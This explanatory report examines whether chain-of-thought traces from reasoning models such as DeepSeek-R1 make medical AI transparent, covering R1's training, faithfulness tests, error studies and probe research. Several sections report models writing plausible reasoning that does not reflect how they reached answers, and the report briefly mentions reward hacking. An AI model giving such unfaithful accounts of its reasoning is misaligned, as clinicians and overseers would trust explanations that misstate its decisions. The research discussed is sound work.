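# Does chain-of-thought reasoning make medical AI decisions more transparent and reliable?

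## How reasoning models produce their reasoning text, and what "transparent" and "reliable" mean

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A chain of thought is the intermediate steps that a model writes out before its final answer. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 (September 2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025), are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Developers usually train them with reinforcement learning, in which a scoring rule grades the model's outputs and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

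These models do well on medical exam questions, and the steps they write look like an account of how they reached a diagnosis. Many medical papers treat them as one. Berger, Khanna and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain*, said reasoning mechanisms enhance "decision transparency and explainability". Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025), in *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, called the written reasoning a solution to the black box problem, the difficulty of finding out why a network with billions of numerical parameters gave a particular output. Whether these claims are right depends partly on how the models produce the steps.

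### Chain-of-thought prompting

Chain-of-thought prompting began as a way of wording the prompt, the text that a user gives the model. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put eight worked examples in front of each question. Each example included the steps leading to the answer, which ordinary examples leave out. In one about tennis balls, Roger starts with 5 balls, two cans of 3 make 6, and 5 plus 6 is 11. With these examples in the prompt, the model wrote steps for the new question too. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, scores more than doubled for the largest models. The benefit only appeared at around 100 billion parameters, and small models wrote fluent but illogical steps and gained nothing.

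Wei and colleagues also investigated why the method works. Accuracy stayed near the baseline when the model wrote a row of dots instead of the steps, and when it wrote the steps after the answer. So, at least on arithmetic, both the content of the steps and their position before the answer mattered. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, 2022) then showed that adding "Let's think step by step" raised scores significantly even without worked examples.

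Wei and colleagues described the chain of thought as "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", but added that how to fully account for the model's computations remained an open question. They read 50 chains that had ended in a correct answer and found that the logic was sound in 48. The other two had reached the right number by coincidence.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

Prompting doesn't change the model itself, whereas reasoning models learn during training to write out their reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the Chinese company DeepSeek's version of that training in unusual detail. Newer models have long since surpassed R1, but much of the medical literature on reasoning models concerns it, and developers of medical models have adopted its training method.

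DeepSeek began with an experimental model, R1-Zero. For each training question, R1-Zero generated 16 outputs, with the reasoning between one pair of markers and the answer between another. A simple program gave each output an accuracy reward if the final answer was correct and a format reward if the output used the markers. DeepSeek put no constraint on the reasoning itself. The approach is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards because a program can check the answer automatically.

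The rewards feed into group-relative policy optimisation, an algorithm from the company's earlier paper *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It compares each output with the others for the same question and computes an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training raises the probability of that output's tokens if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. The algorithm clips large changes in probability to limit each update, and a penalty term keeps the model close to a reference copy of itself.

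### A worked example

Here is an invented question in the style of a licensing exam. "A 61-year-old man arrives with swelling of the lips and tongue that began two hours ago. He has no hives or itching. He takes lisinopril, amlodipine, metformin and atorvastatin. Which drug is the most likely cause?" The correct answer is lisinopril, an ACE inhibitor. ACE inhibitors are blood-pressure drugs known to cause this kind of swelling (angioedema).

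Suppose the model writes eight chains and three of them end on lisinopril. The accuracy rewards are three ones and five zeros, so the mean is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), or 0.484. Each correct chain gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375) ÷ 0.484, about +1.29. Each incorrect chain gets (0 − 0.375) ÷ 0.484, about −0.77. If all eight chains use the markers properly, the format reward adds the same amount to each and doesn't change the advantages.

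The numbers depend on how hard the question is for the model. If seven of the eight chains were right, each right one would get only +0.38 and the wrong one −2.65. If all eight are right, there is nothing to compare, so the later training recipe in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) discards questions on which the samples are all right or all wrong.

Every token in a chain gets that chain's advantage. Suppose one of the three right chains reaches lisinopril through the false claim that ACE inhibitors cause swelling by making the body release histamine. The swelling comes from bradykinin, which the drug stops the body from breaking down. The false claim still gets +1.29, like everything else in the chain. Another right chain might contain three true sentences about diabetes that have no bearing on the choice, and they get +1.29 too. A chain that explains bradykinin correctly but ends with amlodipine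 as the answer gets −0.77 throughout, including for the correct explanation. The answer reward does not depend on whether a step is true or whether the model used it.

DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath* includes a training variant that rewards each reasoning step separately. The company decided against grading steps for R1, arguing that it is hard to define a step, that it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct, and that a learned grader invites reward hacking, in which the model finds outputs that score well without being good. Judging whether a step is correct is no easier in medicine, where it can require a clinician.

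Only experiments can show how much bad reasoning survives this kind of training. True steps that make a right answer more likely will appear more often in above-average chains, so over many thousands of questions the training favours useful steps. This effect is strong in mathematics, where a false step usually makes the final number wrong. It is weaker for multiple-choice questions, because a nonsensical chain still reaches the right answer about a quarter of the time when there are four options. R1's training also included very little medicine. Of about 80,000 reasoning questions, 22,000 were multiple-choice science questions. Nearly a third of those were biology, but only 7.3%, or about 1,600, fell under "other topics such as health and medicine".

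Developers have since applied the same kind of reward to medical questions. For *Fleming-R1*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) first had a teacher model that already had the correct answer write practice chains of reasoning leading to it. They then rewarded only the final answer and the format.

### From R1-Zero to R1

During training, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a US high-school math competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its outputs grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent, though the reward did not depend on these words. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore built R1 with more training stages, and much of that work went into making the reasoning easier to read.

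DeepSeek collected thousands of R1-Zero reasoning chains with correct answers. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more using those as examples, and people checked the results. R1 learned from these to write "I" where R1-Zero tended to write "we". DeepSeek did this mainly to improve the user's experience. It concedes in the *DeepSeek-R1* paper that the style may elicit "unwarranted trust", and that the vivid reasoning patterns mostly reflect the company's own engineering.

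DeepSeek then ran a round of reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language, which made the chains more readable but the model slightly less capable. Next, it had the model write several chains per question, discarded those that had wrong answers, mixed languages or contained long paragraphs, and kept about 600,000. It added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, and used the whole set for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given text. For some questions that a simple rule could not grade, another DeepSeek model compared the output with a reference answer. The prompt for this comparison mentioned the reasoning process, so this was one of the few points where the content of the steps counted. A last round of reinforcement learning added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness.

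The R1 trace a clinician reads is therefore written in a style that people and programs selected. When the trace sounds careful and self-checking, the model may really be checking its work, but the style is weak evidence of that.

### The small "R1" models

The full R1 has 671 billion parameters, more than most hospitals or university groups can easily run. Many medical studies test much smaller models with "R1" in their names. DeepSeek made these by fine-tuning existing open models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on the same 800,000 examples. This is called distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one. DeepSeek applied no reinforcement learning at this stage, so the smaller models were not trained on graded attempts of their own.

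The imitation can be good. On AIME 2024, the distilled 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6%, compared with 47.0% for a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained directly by reinforcement learning. There is more of a gap on science questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions, R1 scored 71.5%, while the distilled models scored 65.2% with 70 billion parameters, 49.1% with 7 billion and 33.8% with 1.5 billion. Only about 10,000 of the 800,000 training examples were science questions.

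So a poor result from a 7-billion-parameter "R1" is weak evidence about R1 itself, and a finding about how the small model's steps relate to its answers may not apply to R1 either. Moëll and colleagues used the full model. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) lists distillation from a stronger teacher, such as GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1, as a prevalent way of giving medical models their reasoning.

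### The trace and the response

A reasoning model's output has two parts. The reasoning trace is the full chain of thought, which R1 puts between "think" tags. The response comes after it and contains the answer, often with a short justification. When an ordinary model is prompted to reason "step by step", the chain of thought is part of the response.

Training shapes the reasoning trace and the response differently. R1-Zero's response gave only the final answer, so when DeepSeek trained R1, it had another model write readable solutions from the traces, with instructions to add no new steps. In the last training stage, DeepSeek based the helpfulness reward only on the response, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, and based the harmlessness reward on both. A justification in the response can therefore be more polished than the trace, and it is not guaranteed to summarize the trace accurately.

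Studies differ in whether they examine the trace or the response. Moëll and colleagues told R1 to answer with a single letter, so the response contained no justification and they could study its reasoning only through the trace. For multiple-choice questions, the grading program in *Medmarks*, a suite of 30 medical benchmarks (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), removes any leftover trace and scores the answer. Clinicians using a commercial product may have only the response to examine, since some providers summarise or withhold the trace.

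### What "transparent" and "reliable" can mean

Calling a model "transparent" or "reliable" can mean several things, each of which needs its own evidence. A model is transparent in a weak sense if people can read its reasoning steps, and in a strong sense if those steps also show what produced the answer. "Reliable" can refer to exam scores, the truth of the steps, or performance in a hospital. The chain with the histamine error shows that a model can do well on one of these and badly on another.

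Its accuracy is perfect, because accuracy measures only the share of final answers that match the key. The usual test of accuracy in medicine is MedQA. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced it, using questions from real and mock licensing exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. The English part has 12,723 questions, 1,273 of them in the test set. Each has four options and one right answer. Some questions ask for a single fact. Others describe a patient, such as a 27-year-old man with painful urination after unprotected sex, white cells in his urine and a negative culture (the answer is chlamydia). The best system in 2020 got 36.7% of the English questions right, while guessing would get 25%. MedQA is no longer hard for the leading models. R1 correctly answered 93 of the 100 questions that Moëll and colleagues gave it, and the average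 in *Medmarks* across dozens of models, many of them small, was 78.4%.

Medical correctness of the steps is a separate property, and the histamine chain lacks it. The error does not lower the exam score, but it could harm a patient. Antihistamines and adrenaline, the standard treatment for allergic swelling, often do little against swelling caused by bradykinin, so a doctor who accepted the chain's mechanism along with its answer could lose time on the wrong drugs.

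Many readers would miss it, because ordinary allergic swelling does involve histamine. The chain is plausible. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. According to the paper, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

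The question could also mention that the man's daughter thinks the lisinopril did it. If the model chose lisinopril because of her remark, and would have chosen amlodipine had she named that, then a trace that mentions only histamine is unfaithful, however convincing it looks. It would still be unfaithful if it described bradykinin correctly. But if the question doesn't mention the daughter and the histamine step really did drive the choice, so that correcting it would change the answer, the trace is faithful and medically wrong. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) explicitly allows for this, since a model can itself reason incorrectly.

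Researchers use "faithful" in somewhat different ways. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* requires an explanation to identify every causally important factor and correctly describe how the factors relate. An explanation that leaves out the daughter fails that standard. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies that an omission may make a chain incomplete, as any summary is, rather than unfaithful. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) distinguishes whether an explanation reflects the decision process from whether the answer causally depends on the written trace.

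Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers use indirect tests, such as editing the question or the chain of thought and checking whether the answer changes. As *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes, these tests rest on different assumptions, their results can vary across tasks and models, and validating them is an open problem. A "faithfulness" percentage in a medical paper is the result of one such test.

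Clinical validation is evidence that a system works safely with real patients, clinicians and workflows. A model could have all the other properties without it. The exam question includes a complete drug list and four options, but in an emergency department the man may be unable to speak, the list in his record may be two years old, and the first task is to keep his airway open.

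## The view that visible reasoning lets clinicians check a model

The main argument for visible reasoning is that it gives doctors more to check. If a model answers only "lisinopril", a doctor can only compare that answer with her own, but if it also writes out its steps, she can compare each one with a guideline or a textbook. In the angioedema example, looking up how ACE inhibitors cause swelling would expose the histamine error even though the answer is right.

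In *Reasoning-driven large language models in medicine*, a Viewpoint in The Lancet Digital Health, Wang, Xiong and colleagues argued that the black-box nature of earlier language models had limited their use in health care. They wrote that models that reveal their intermediate steps offer "transparency and traceability", which could improve clinical adoption. They examined OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, and said that real-world validation was still needed.

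Several surveys take the same position. *Critique of impure reason* even equates the study of a medical model's reasoning behaviour with explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI outputs understandable. Berger and colleagues describe a more practical version called Layered Chain-of-Thought, which splits the reasoning into layers so that software or a human expert can check each one before the model continues. In triage, this could let someone catch a false claim before a treatment decision is based on it. Berger and colleagues also cite a system that stages lung cancer from pathology reports. It agreed with expert annotations 92% of the time and gave a readable rationale for each staging decision. This case suits the argument because a pathologist can check each rationale against the report it came from.

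Open models strengthen the case. DeepSeek published R1's weights (its numerical parameters), so a hospital can run the model on its own machines, keep patient data on site and store every reasoning trace. OpenAI hides the full traces of o1 and o3, and Moëll and colleagues count R1's visible reasoning as an advantage over those models. *Application and challenges of DeepSeek in primary care in China* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that many Chinese primary care settings have adopted DeepSeek models, and says the visible chain of thought enhances transparency for users. It also lists limited interpretability among DeepSeek's problems.

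Running the full R1 in-house takes powerful hardware. Peng, Chen and Shih (2025), in *DeepSeek is open-access and the next AI disrupter for radiology*, cite a report that one server with eight high-end H200 processors can run it. They also note that DeepSeek kept its training data and training code private, which limits what a hospital can inspect. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Locally-deployed vs. cloud-based AI in healthcare*, estimated that the full model needs at least 350 GB of graphics memory. To simulate a small clinic, they ran the distilled 8-billion-parameter "R1" on a laptop with 8 GB. It got 55.0% of 1,000 MedQA questions right, compared with 89.5% for the full R1 accessed over the internet. So a small clinic that runs a model on its own hardware is probably reading the reasoning traces of one much weaker than the full R1.

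### Seven wrong answers from DeepSeek-R1

Moëll and colleagues tested the argument on real reasoning traces. They gave R1 100 randomly chosen MedQA questions, few enough for people to read the reasoning, and it got 93 right. They broke the traces for the other seven into decision points about diagnosis and treatment, and the one clinician on the team compared these with medical best practice. The team also rated the harm that could result from acting on each answer.

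| Question | Correct answer | R1's answer | Main fault | Rated harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby of 3 weeks with green vomit | Pancreatic bud migrated abnormally | Duodenum failed to open | Trace and response disagree | High |
| Man of 68 with leg pain | Heparin drip | Surgical clot removal | Skipped the immediate step | High |
| Woman of 48 with a light-sensitive rash | Phlebotomy (drawing off blood) | Hydroxychloroquine | Gave normal iron stores too much weight | Moderate |
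| Baby of 5 weeks with a heart murmur | Indomethacin | Surgery | Ruled out the drug on age alone | Moderate |
| Woman of 58 with respiratory failure | Thromboembolism | Pulmonary hypertension | Fixed on tissue details | Low |
| Properties of an enzyme | Low Km, low Vmax | Low Km, high Vmax | Overstated the enzyme's capacity | Low |
| Woman of 53 with flushing from niacin | Ibuprofen | Switch to fenofibrate | Dropped the drug instead of treating the side effect | Low |

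In the leg case, R1 correctly recognised acute limb ischaemia, a sudden loss of blood supply. It identified the man's atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can send clots into the arteries, as a key risk factor. It also applied the Rutherford classification, which grades how close a limb is to being lost, and stressed the urgency. But it chose surgery to remove the clot, when the correct answer was heparin, which stops a clot from growing while the team prepares to remove it. The clinician concluded that R1 had skipped this first step and gone straight to the definitive treatment, a mistake that could lead to the loss of the leg.

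A vascular surgeon who saw only the answer might well have noticed the missing heparin. But the trace also showed that R1 had the diagnosis right, and it contained a second error that was not visible in the answer. R1 had written that thrombolysis, which dissolves clots with drugs, is contraindicated when the clot has travelled from elsewhere in the body, and the clinician marked this as false. A reader who caught this error would know to distrust R1 on the next patient for whom thrombolysis is an option.

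In the case of the vomiting baby, R1's response gave a different answer from the one it had reached in its trace. Green vomit in a newborn suggests a blocked bowel. In the trace, R1 settled on the option that part of the pancreas had migrated abnormally before birth, which can leave a ring of tissue squeezing the duodenum, the first part of the small bowel. Its response then gave the letter for another option, that the duodenum had never opened. The pancreas was the better answer, because a complete blockage would normally show up well before three weeks of age.

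Moëll and colleagues take this as a reason to show clinicians both the trace and the response, since a doctor who saw only the response would have seen only the wrong diagnosis. Their argument is reasonable, and a program could flag such mismatches. But the mismatch, which occurred in one of 100 questions, is also evidence against treating the trace as an account of R1's decision, because the trace supported a different answer from the one R1 gave.

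The team also gave the seven failed questions to ChatGPT-4o, an ordinary model, and told it to reason before answering. It got six right, and a physician judged six of its seven chains to be recognisable medical reasoning. Moëll and colleagues conclude that prompting can make ordinary models checkable too. Comparing the two models' answers may be an easier check, since it would have flagged six of R1's seven errors without anyone reading a trace. The team did not ask ChatGPT-4o the other 93 questions, so it is unknown how many false alarms this would have raised.

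### How hard it was to locate the errors

Unlike a clinician on a ward, the clinician in this study knew that each trace had gone wrong and what it should have concluded, because the team had compared R1's answers with the key before examining the seven wrong ones. Knowing that heparin is the answer makes a skipped heparin step much easier to find.

Even so, the paper's descriptions of the errors conflict. According to one passage on the baby, R1 anchored on a blocked duodenum, but according to another, it initially ruled that out and reasoned correctly. In one account of the niacin case, R1 correctly identified niacin as the cause of the flushing and ruled out a tumour. In another, it wrongly blamed the flushing on rare tumours. Two accounts of the enzyme error differ on whether the enzyme's Vmax, its maximum working speed, is actually high or low. These may be slips in the write-up, but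 they concern where the reasoning went wrong, which is what the method is supposed to show.

With only one clinical reader, there was no way to measure whether a second would have found the same faults. *Punching Above Its Weight*, a comparison of R1 and o1 on questions about pancreatic cancer, measured agreement between raters. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.81 for the quality of the responses and 0.62 for the logic and error handling of the reasoning. The raters gave R1 full marks for reasoning on 75% of its responses and o1 on only 5%. However, the two models did not differ significantly in accuracy, so a high reasoning score was little help in deciding which model to trust.

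Moëll and colleagues describe R1's reasoning in the 93 correct cases as sound, but they applied their error protocol only to the seven cases it got wrong. Their analysis would have left out a trace like the histamine one, which reached the right answer despite a false step. Larger studies have since graded the reasoning steps directly.

### Longer reasoning and wrong answers

In the study, R1's reasoning traces averaged 3,648 characters when the answer was right and 8,118 when it was wrong (p = 0.032). Moëll and colleagues proposed 5,000 characters as a practical threshold below which a trace deserves more confidence. They suggested displaying the length prominently and automatically rerunning long attempts with a note that the reasoning is likely incorrect.

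This check would be very convenient, since it requires no medical knowledge and no reading, but seven errors are too few to estimate the effect precisely. The published means and standard deviations (SDs of 2,132 characters for right answers and 4,277 for wrong ones) give a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about 500 to 8,400 characters, so the true difference could be very large or too small to be useful.

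As a rough estimate from the same figures, 18 to 24 of the 93 correct traces would exceed 5,000 characters, depending on whether the lengths follow a bell curve or a right-skewed one. If all seven wrong traces did too, about three in four flagged answers would be correct. The flag would still be useful, because a flagged answer would have about a 25% chance of being wrong, compared with 7% for answers overall. But the proposed rerun would tell the model that its reasoning was probably wrong when it was usually right, which could lead it to change correct answers.

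Those numbers are also optimistic, because the threshold came from the same 100 questions used to evaluate it. Moëll and colleagues did not test it on new questions. It could be tested on data from He and colleagues, who logged R1's output, including its reasoning, for 1,000 MedQA questions, about 105 of which it got wrong. They analysed accuracy, speed and connection failures, but not trace length.

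Other work also suggests that wrong answers tend to come with longer reasoning. *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios* (Bajwa, Hoyt and colleagues, 2026) tested both models on 162 clinical vignettes. R1's wrong answers typically came with longer chains, including one of 56 steps, though the team did not test the difference statistically. Outside medicine, *U-Space* (2026) found that the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one on four benchmarks. The lengths of right and wrong traces overlapped too much to show whether any single answer was right.

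How well output length separates right answers from wrong ones depends on the test and the model. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured this in eight model settings using AUROC, which here is the chance that a random right answer has a shorter output than a random wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. On multiple-choice questions, the values ranged from 0.52 to 0.80. The figures from Moëll and colleagues imply a value of about 0.83 if the lengths follow bell curves, which is above that range and may be partly luck. Length also transferred less well to new benchmarks than the other signals Althoubi tested.

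Clinicians may have fewer errors to catch in newer models. Bajwa and colleagues saw no overthinking in Gemini 3 Pro. When it had to answer in free text, the clinicians considered 17 of its 18 "errors" reasonable answers that did not match the key. At least one of R1's seven errors is similarly debatable, since Moëll and colleagues themselves describe hydroxychloroquine as an alternative first-line treatment for the woman's rash.

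It is also unclear why long traces go with errors. Moëll and colleagues suspect overthinking, in which continued reasoning leads the model into error. In *Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent* (2026), hallucination scores stayed near 0.12 for the first four steps and rose to 0.39 beyond the sixth, which fits this idea. But hard questions could produce both long traces and wrong answers. In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025), models did worse on the items with long traces even when they answered those items without reasoning. Question length may also matter. *Performance of DeepSeek-R1, ChatGPT (GPT-o3-mini), and Gemini 2.0 Flash* reports that DeepSeek's accuracy on 200 German exam questions fell as the questions got longer. If difficulty is the explanation, a long trace can still serve as a warning, but cutting the reasoning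 short would not prevent the errors.

### What the view needs to be true

Clinicians can check a model by reading its reasoning only if they can find a mistake without already knowing the answer, in the time available on a ward. Peng and colleagues found R1's responses so wordy that they could overwhelm the people reviewing them, and left open how much the detailed reasoning adds. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), a study outside medicine, people who tried to diagnose faulty traces complained of the length and lost track of which premise led to which conclusion. They often fell back on web searches and their own knowledge. A clinician can do the same, but then the trace is only as useful as the outside check. *Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent* describes failures as hardest to detect when the reasoning looks right but rests on invented medical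 knowledge.

A doctor who has confirmed every step, and sees that together they justify the answer, has good grounds to accept it even if the model reached it another way. Moëll and colleagues also hope to learn from the traces which errors in "thinking or knowledge" caused R1's wrong answers, and to use those errors to train better models. For that, the steps must have influenced the answer.

Their study did not test whether the skipped heparin step caused the error. Researchers could test this by inserting the step into R1's trace, letting the model continue and seeing whether it switched to the heparin drip. If it did, the clinician would have found a cause of the error. If R1 still chose surgery, the skipped step would be a flaw in the text but a poor explanation of the choice. *Medical Reasoning in the Era of LLMs* (2025), a review of 60 studies, lists this gap between plausible and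 faithful reasoning among the field's critical challenges.

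## The view that a chain of thought is not an explanation

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, a position paper by Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford and 15 co-authors, makes the fullest case against treating a chain of thought as an explanation of a model's decision. They released it in July 2025 and revised it in November 2026. Barez and colleagues accept that writing out steps often improves a model's answers, but they argue that the steps don't show why the model gave an answer until someone has tested whether the steps affected it.

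People who hold this view worry about misplaced trust. *Critique of impure reason* presents greater trust among clinicians and patients as an expected benefit of transparency, but a plausible chain of thought can increase trust even when the chain omits the spurious correlation behind a recommendation.

### Four conditions for a faithful explanation

Barez and colleagues divide faithfulness into four conditions, which a case invented for this report will illustrate. A 34-year-old woman who takes the combined contraceptive pill has a swollen, painful left calf three days after a long flight. A model writes a few reasoning steps and answers "deep vein thrombosis", a clot in a leg vein.

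A single step in a chain of thought is causally relevant if changing it can change the conclusion. One check is to replace the step with its negation. Suppose a step reads "the left calf is 4 cm wider than the right". If someone changes this to "both calves measure the same" and the model still answers "thrombosis", the step fails this check.

Causal dependence means that the stated reasoning produced the conclusion. Suppose the referral letter listed a suspected clot, and the model would have repeated any diagnosis in the letter. The swelling, the flight and the pill are good reasons to suspect a clot, but they did not produce the model's answer.

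A chain of thought is complete only if it mentions every critical cause of the answer. If the model would have answered "muscle strain" without the flight, a chain that mentions only the swelling and the pill is incomplete, even if both influenced the answer.

Soundness means the reasoning follows the right standards, such as logic or medical knowledge. A chain of thought is unsound if it says a normal D-dimer confirms a clot, because a normal result on this blood test makes a clot less likely.

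The paper is inconsistent about soundness. It first describes soundness as not strictly required, then calls all four conditions jointly necessary. The looser reading, in which an explanation need not be sound, suits medicine better, because a clinician looking for the cause of an error wants an accurate account of the reasoning behind it, even when that reasoning is bad.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, a reply to Barez and colleagues, disputes the completeness condition. The two papers are closer than their titles suggest, since both allow a chain to leave out most of the computation. They disagree about chains that leave out something decisive, such as the flight.

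### Why the text and the computation can differ

Barez and colleagues trace the problem to the transformer, the network design behind current language models. A transformer's many components work in parallel. Asked for 24 ÷ 3, it may retrieve a memorised fact, relate the numbers to the eight times table and compute the division, all at once. A chain of thought is a sequence of sentences, so it can follow only one of these paths at a time. The paper cites Dutta and colleagues (2024), who found such parallel pathways in a language model, and says that the written chain includes only part of this processing and often loses detail.

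Several of these paths can lead to the same answer. If a model can find √144 from memory, from a procedure or from similar problems, deleting "144 = 12 × 12" from its chain doesn't change its answer of 12. Researchers call this the Hydra effect, because another path takes over when one is blocked.

Redundancy also makes the tests harder to interpret. A doctor who diagnoses a heart attack from both an ECG and a blood test would keep the diagnosis if either result went missing, even though she used both. Similarly, a step can fail the relevance test even though the model used it. This may explain a result on medical exam questions in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026). Step-by-step prompting raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B by 76 percentage points, while removing any single step changed about 1% of answers. But the model wrote several steps for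 only 38% of the questions, so the two figures may not cover the same cases.

Finally, the model condenses its internal activity into one short, plausible narrative. Researchers who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 found that it combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". When they asked how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. Barez and colleagues class this kind of failure as "lossy, not false", which seems generous, since the model described a method it had not used. The model also gave this description after answering, whereas a chain of thought written beforehand can at least influence the answer.

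The evidence for these mechanisms comes mainly from small models and short problems. The paper acknowledges that findings from models such as Llama-2 7B may not carry over to larger ones, but argues that the mismatch will probably persist because the architecture is the same. That makes unfaithful chains likely in medical models too, but it doesn't show how common they are.

### The survey of 1,000 papers

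To find out how often researchers rely on chains of thought as explanations, Barez and colleagues collected the 1,000 most recent papers on the preprint server arXiv that mentioned chain of thought in the abstract and were at least eight pages long. The papers dated from 30 April 2024 to 5 June 2025. GPT-4o read up to 12,000 characters of excerpts from each paper and rated this reliance on a five-level scale. Papers at the lowest level made no claim about interpretability, those at the second mentioned it only as passing rhetoric, and those at the third showed chains to people as explanations. At the top two levels, a paper's method or safety case depended on the chain being a true account of the model's computation.

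GPT-4o put 21.7% of the papers in the top two levels, including 14 of the 35 medical papers (40%). The instructions listed diagnosing a model's errors from its traces as an example of such dependence, and Moëll and colleagues hoped to do this with R1's seven wrong answers.

With only 35 medical papers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 56% even if every label is right, and many may be wrong. In one check, a person classified 100 random papers without seeing GPT-4o's labels. The two agreed to within one level on 80%, but GPT-4o put ten papers in the top two levels that the person did not. If GPT-4o placed about 22 of the 100 there, the same rate as in the full set, the person rejected nearly half of those labels. Most of the ten papers used chains of thought inside a method, for example as a reward signal, without claiming to explain anything. The team also did manual checks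 in medicine and two other high-stakes fields, but these seem to have tested whether each paper belonged to the field.

The figures also changed between versions. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025), the earlier version, found the assumption in 16 of 42 medical papers (38%) and 17 of 27 papers on autonomous systems (63%). The revision found it in 14 of 37 papers on autonomous robots (38%), a drop of 25 points, while the medical share barely changed. The result for a single field can therefore depend heavily on how the team sorts the papers. The search also missed articles that appeared only in medical journals. The survey is good evidence that medical AI researchers often make the assumption, but 40% is a rough estimate of how often.

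### What the paper proposes

Barez and colleagues do not want developers to hide or abandon chains of thought. They make three proposals:

1. Researchers and users should not treat a chain as sufficient for interpretability without additional verification.
2. They should adopt rigorous tests of faithfulness that suit the decision at hand.
3. They should report the results next to any claim that a chain explains a model, while still using chains to communicate and to monitor models.

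The paper's proposed tests include planting hints, rewriting or deleting steps, and tracing steps to activations, the intermediate values inside the network. But a chain that includes every planted hint may still leave out other influences. An edited chain may look so unlike the model's own writing that the model's response to the edit shows little about normal use. Methods that examine the network's internals in detail often scale poorly. The paper does not specify which tests to require or what counts as passing, so a hospital could not yet base a purchasing rule on the proposals.

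### The reply that hard tasks force a model to use its steps

A transformer sends each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can do in sequence before it writes something. If a problem needs more, the model has to write down intermediate results and build on them. The chain is then part of the computation, as written working is for a person doing long division. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, finds it more useful to treat the chain as a scratchpad that helps with sequential memory or planning than as a narrative about the model's reasoning.

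The best evidence on a large reasoning model comes from Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the full R1's final answer from its activations at each point in the trace. They also had another model read the text so far and judge whether R1 had settled on an answer. On MMLU, a broad exam that mostly tests recall, the probe could often predict the answer at the start, long before the text revealed it. In 215 of 522 traces, the probe's confidence was at least 90% from the first step to the last. When asked what "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, but the probe's confidence did not change.

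For R1, the probe and the reader improved together as the trace went on in GPQA Diamond, the set of graduate-level science questions. The gap between their rates of improvement was 0.012, compared with 0.417 on MMLU. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS-120B, with gaps of 0.227 on GPQA Diamond and 0.435 on MMLU, so difficult questions don't guarantee that the reader improves as fast as the probe. Among R1 and its distilled versions, the probe could generally detect the answer earlier in larger models. This weakens the hope that chains will become more faithful as models improve, because a better model needs its written steps for fewer questions on the same exam.

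Jia and Mu (2026) tested the same idea in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* by altering the text. They took chains that had led to correct answers, corrupted one step, removed everything after it and had the model continue. Google's Gemma-2-9B then ended on a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on school math, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. The rate was 18.4% for clinical knowledge and 25.0% for anatomy. The distilled 7-billion-parameter "R1" followed the corrupted step far less often, only 2.7% of the time on MMLU.

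These results support the reply, but the three models Jia and Mu tested were all small. Some of the corrupted steps confidently stated a wrong answer, and an unsure model may accept such a statement even if it doesn't depend on its own steps in the same way. The relevant difficulty is also how hard a question is for the particular model, which may differ from how hard doctors find it.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) points out that a chain can be necessary and still omit information in the prompt that matters. A model might need written steps to work out the dose of an anticoagulant from a patient's weight and kidney function, yet never mention that it chose the drug because of a remark in the referral letter. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, also found that reasoning models typically settle on an answer well before the chain ends,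 and that the remaining steps do not change that answer's probability.

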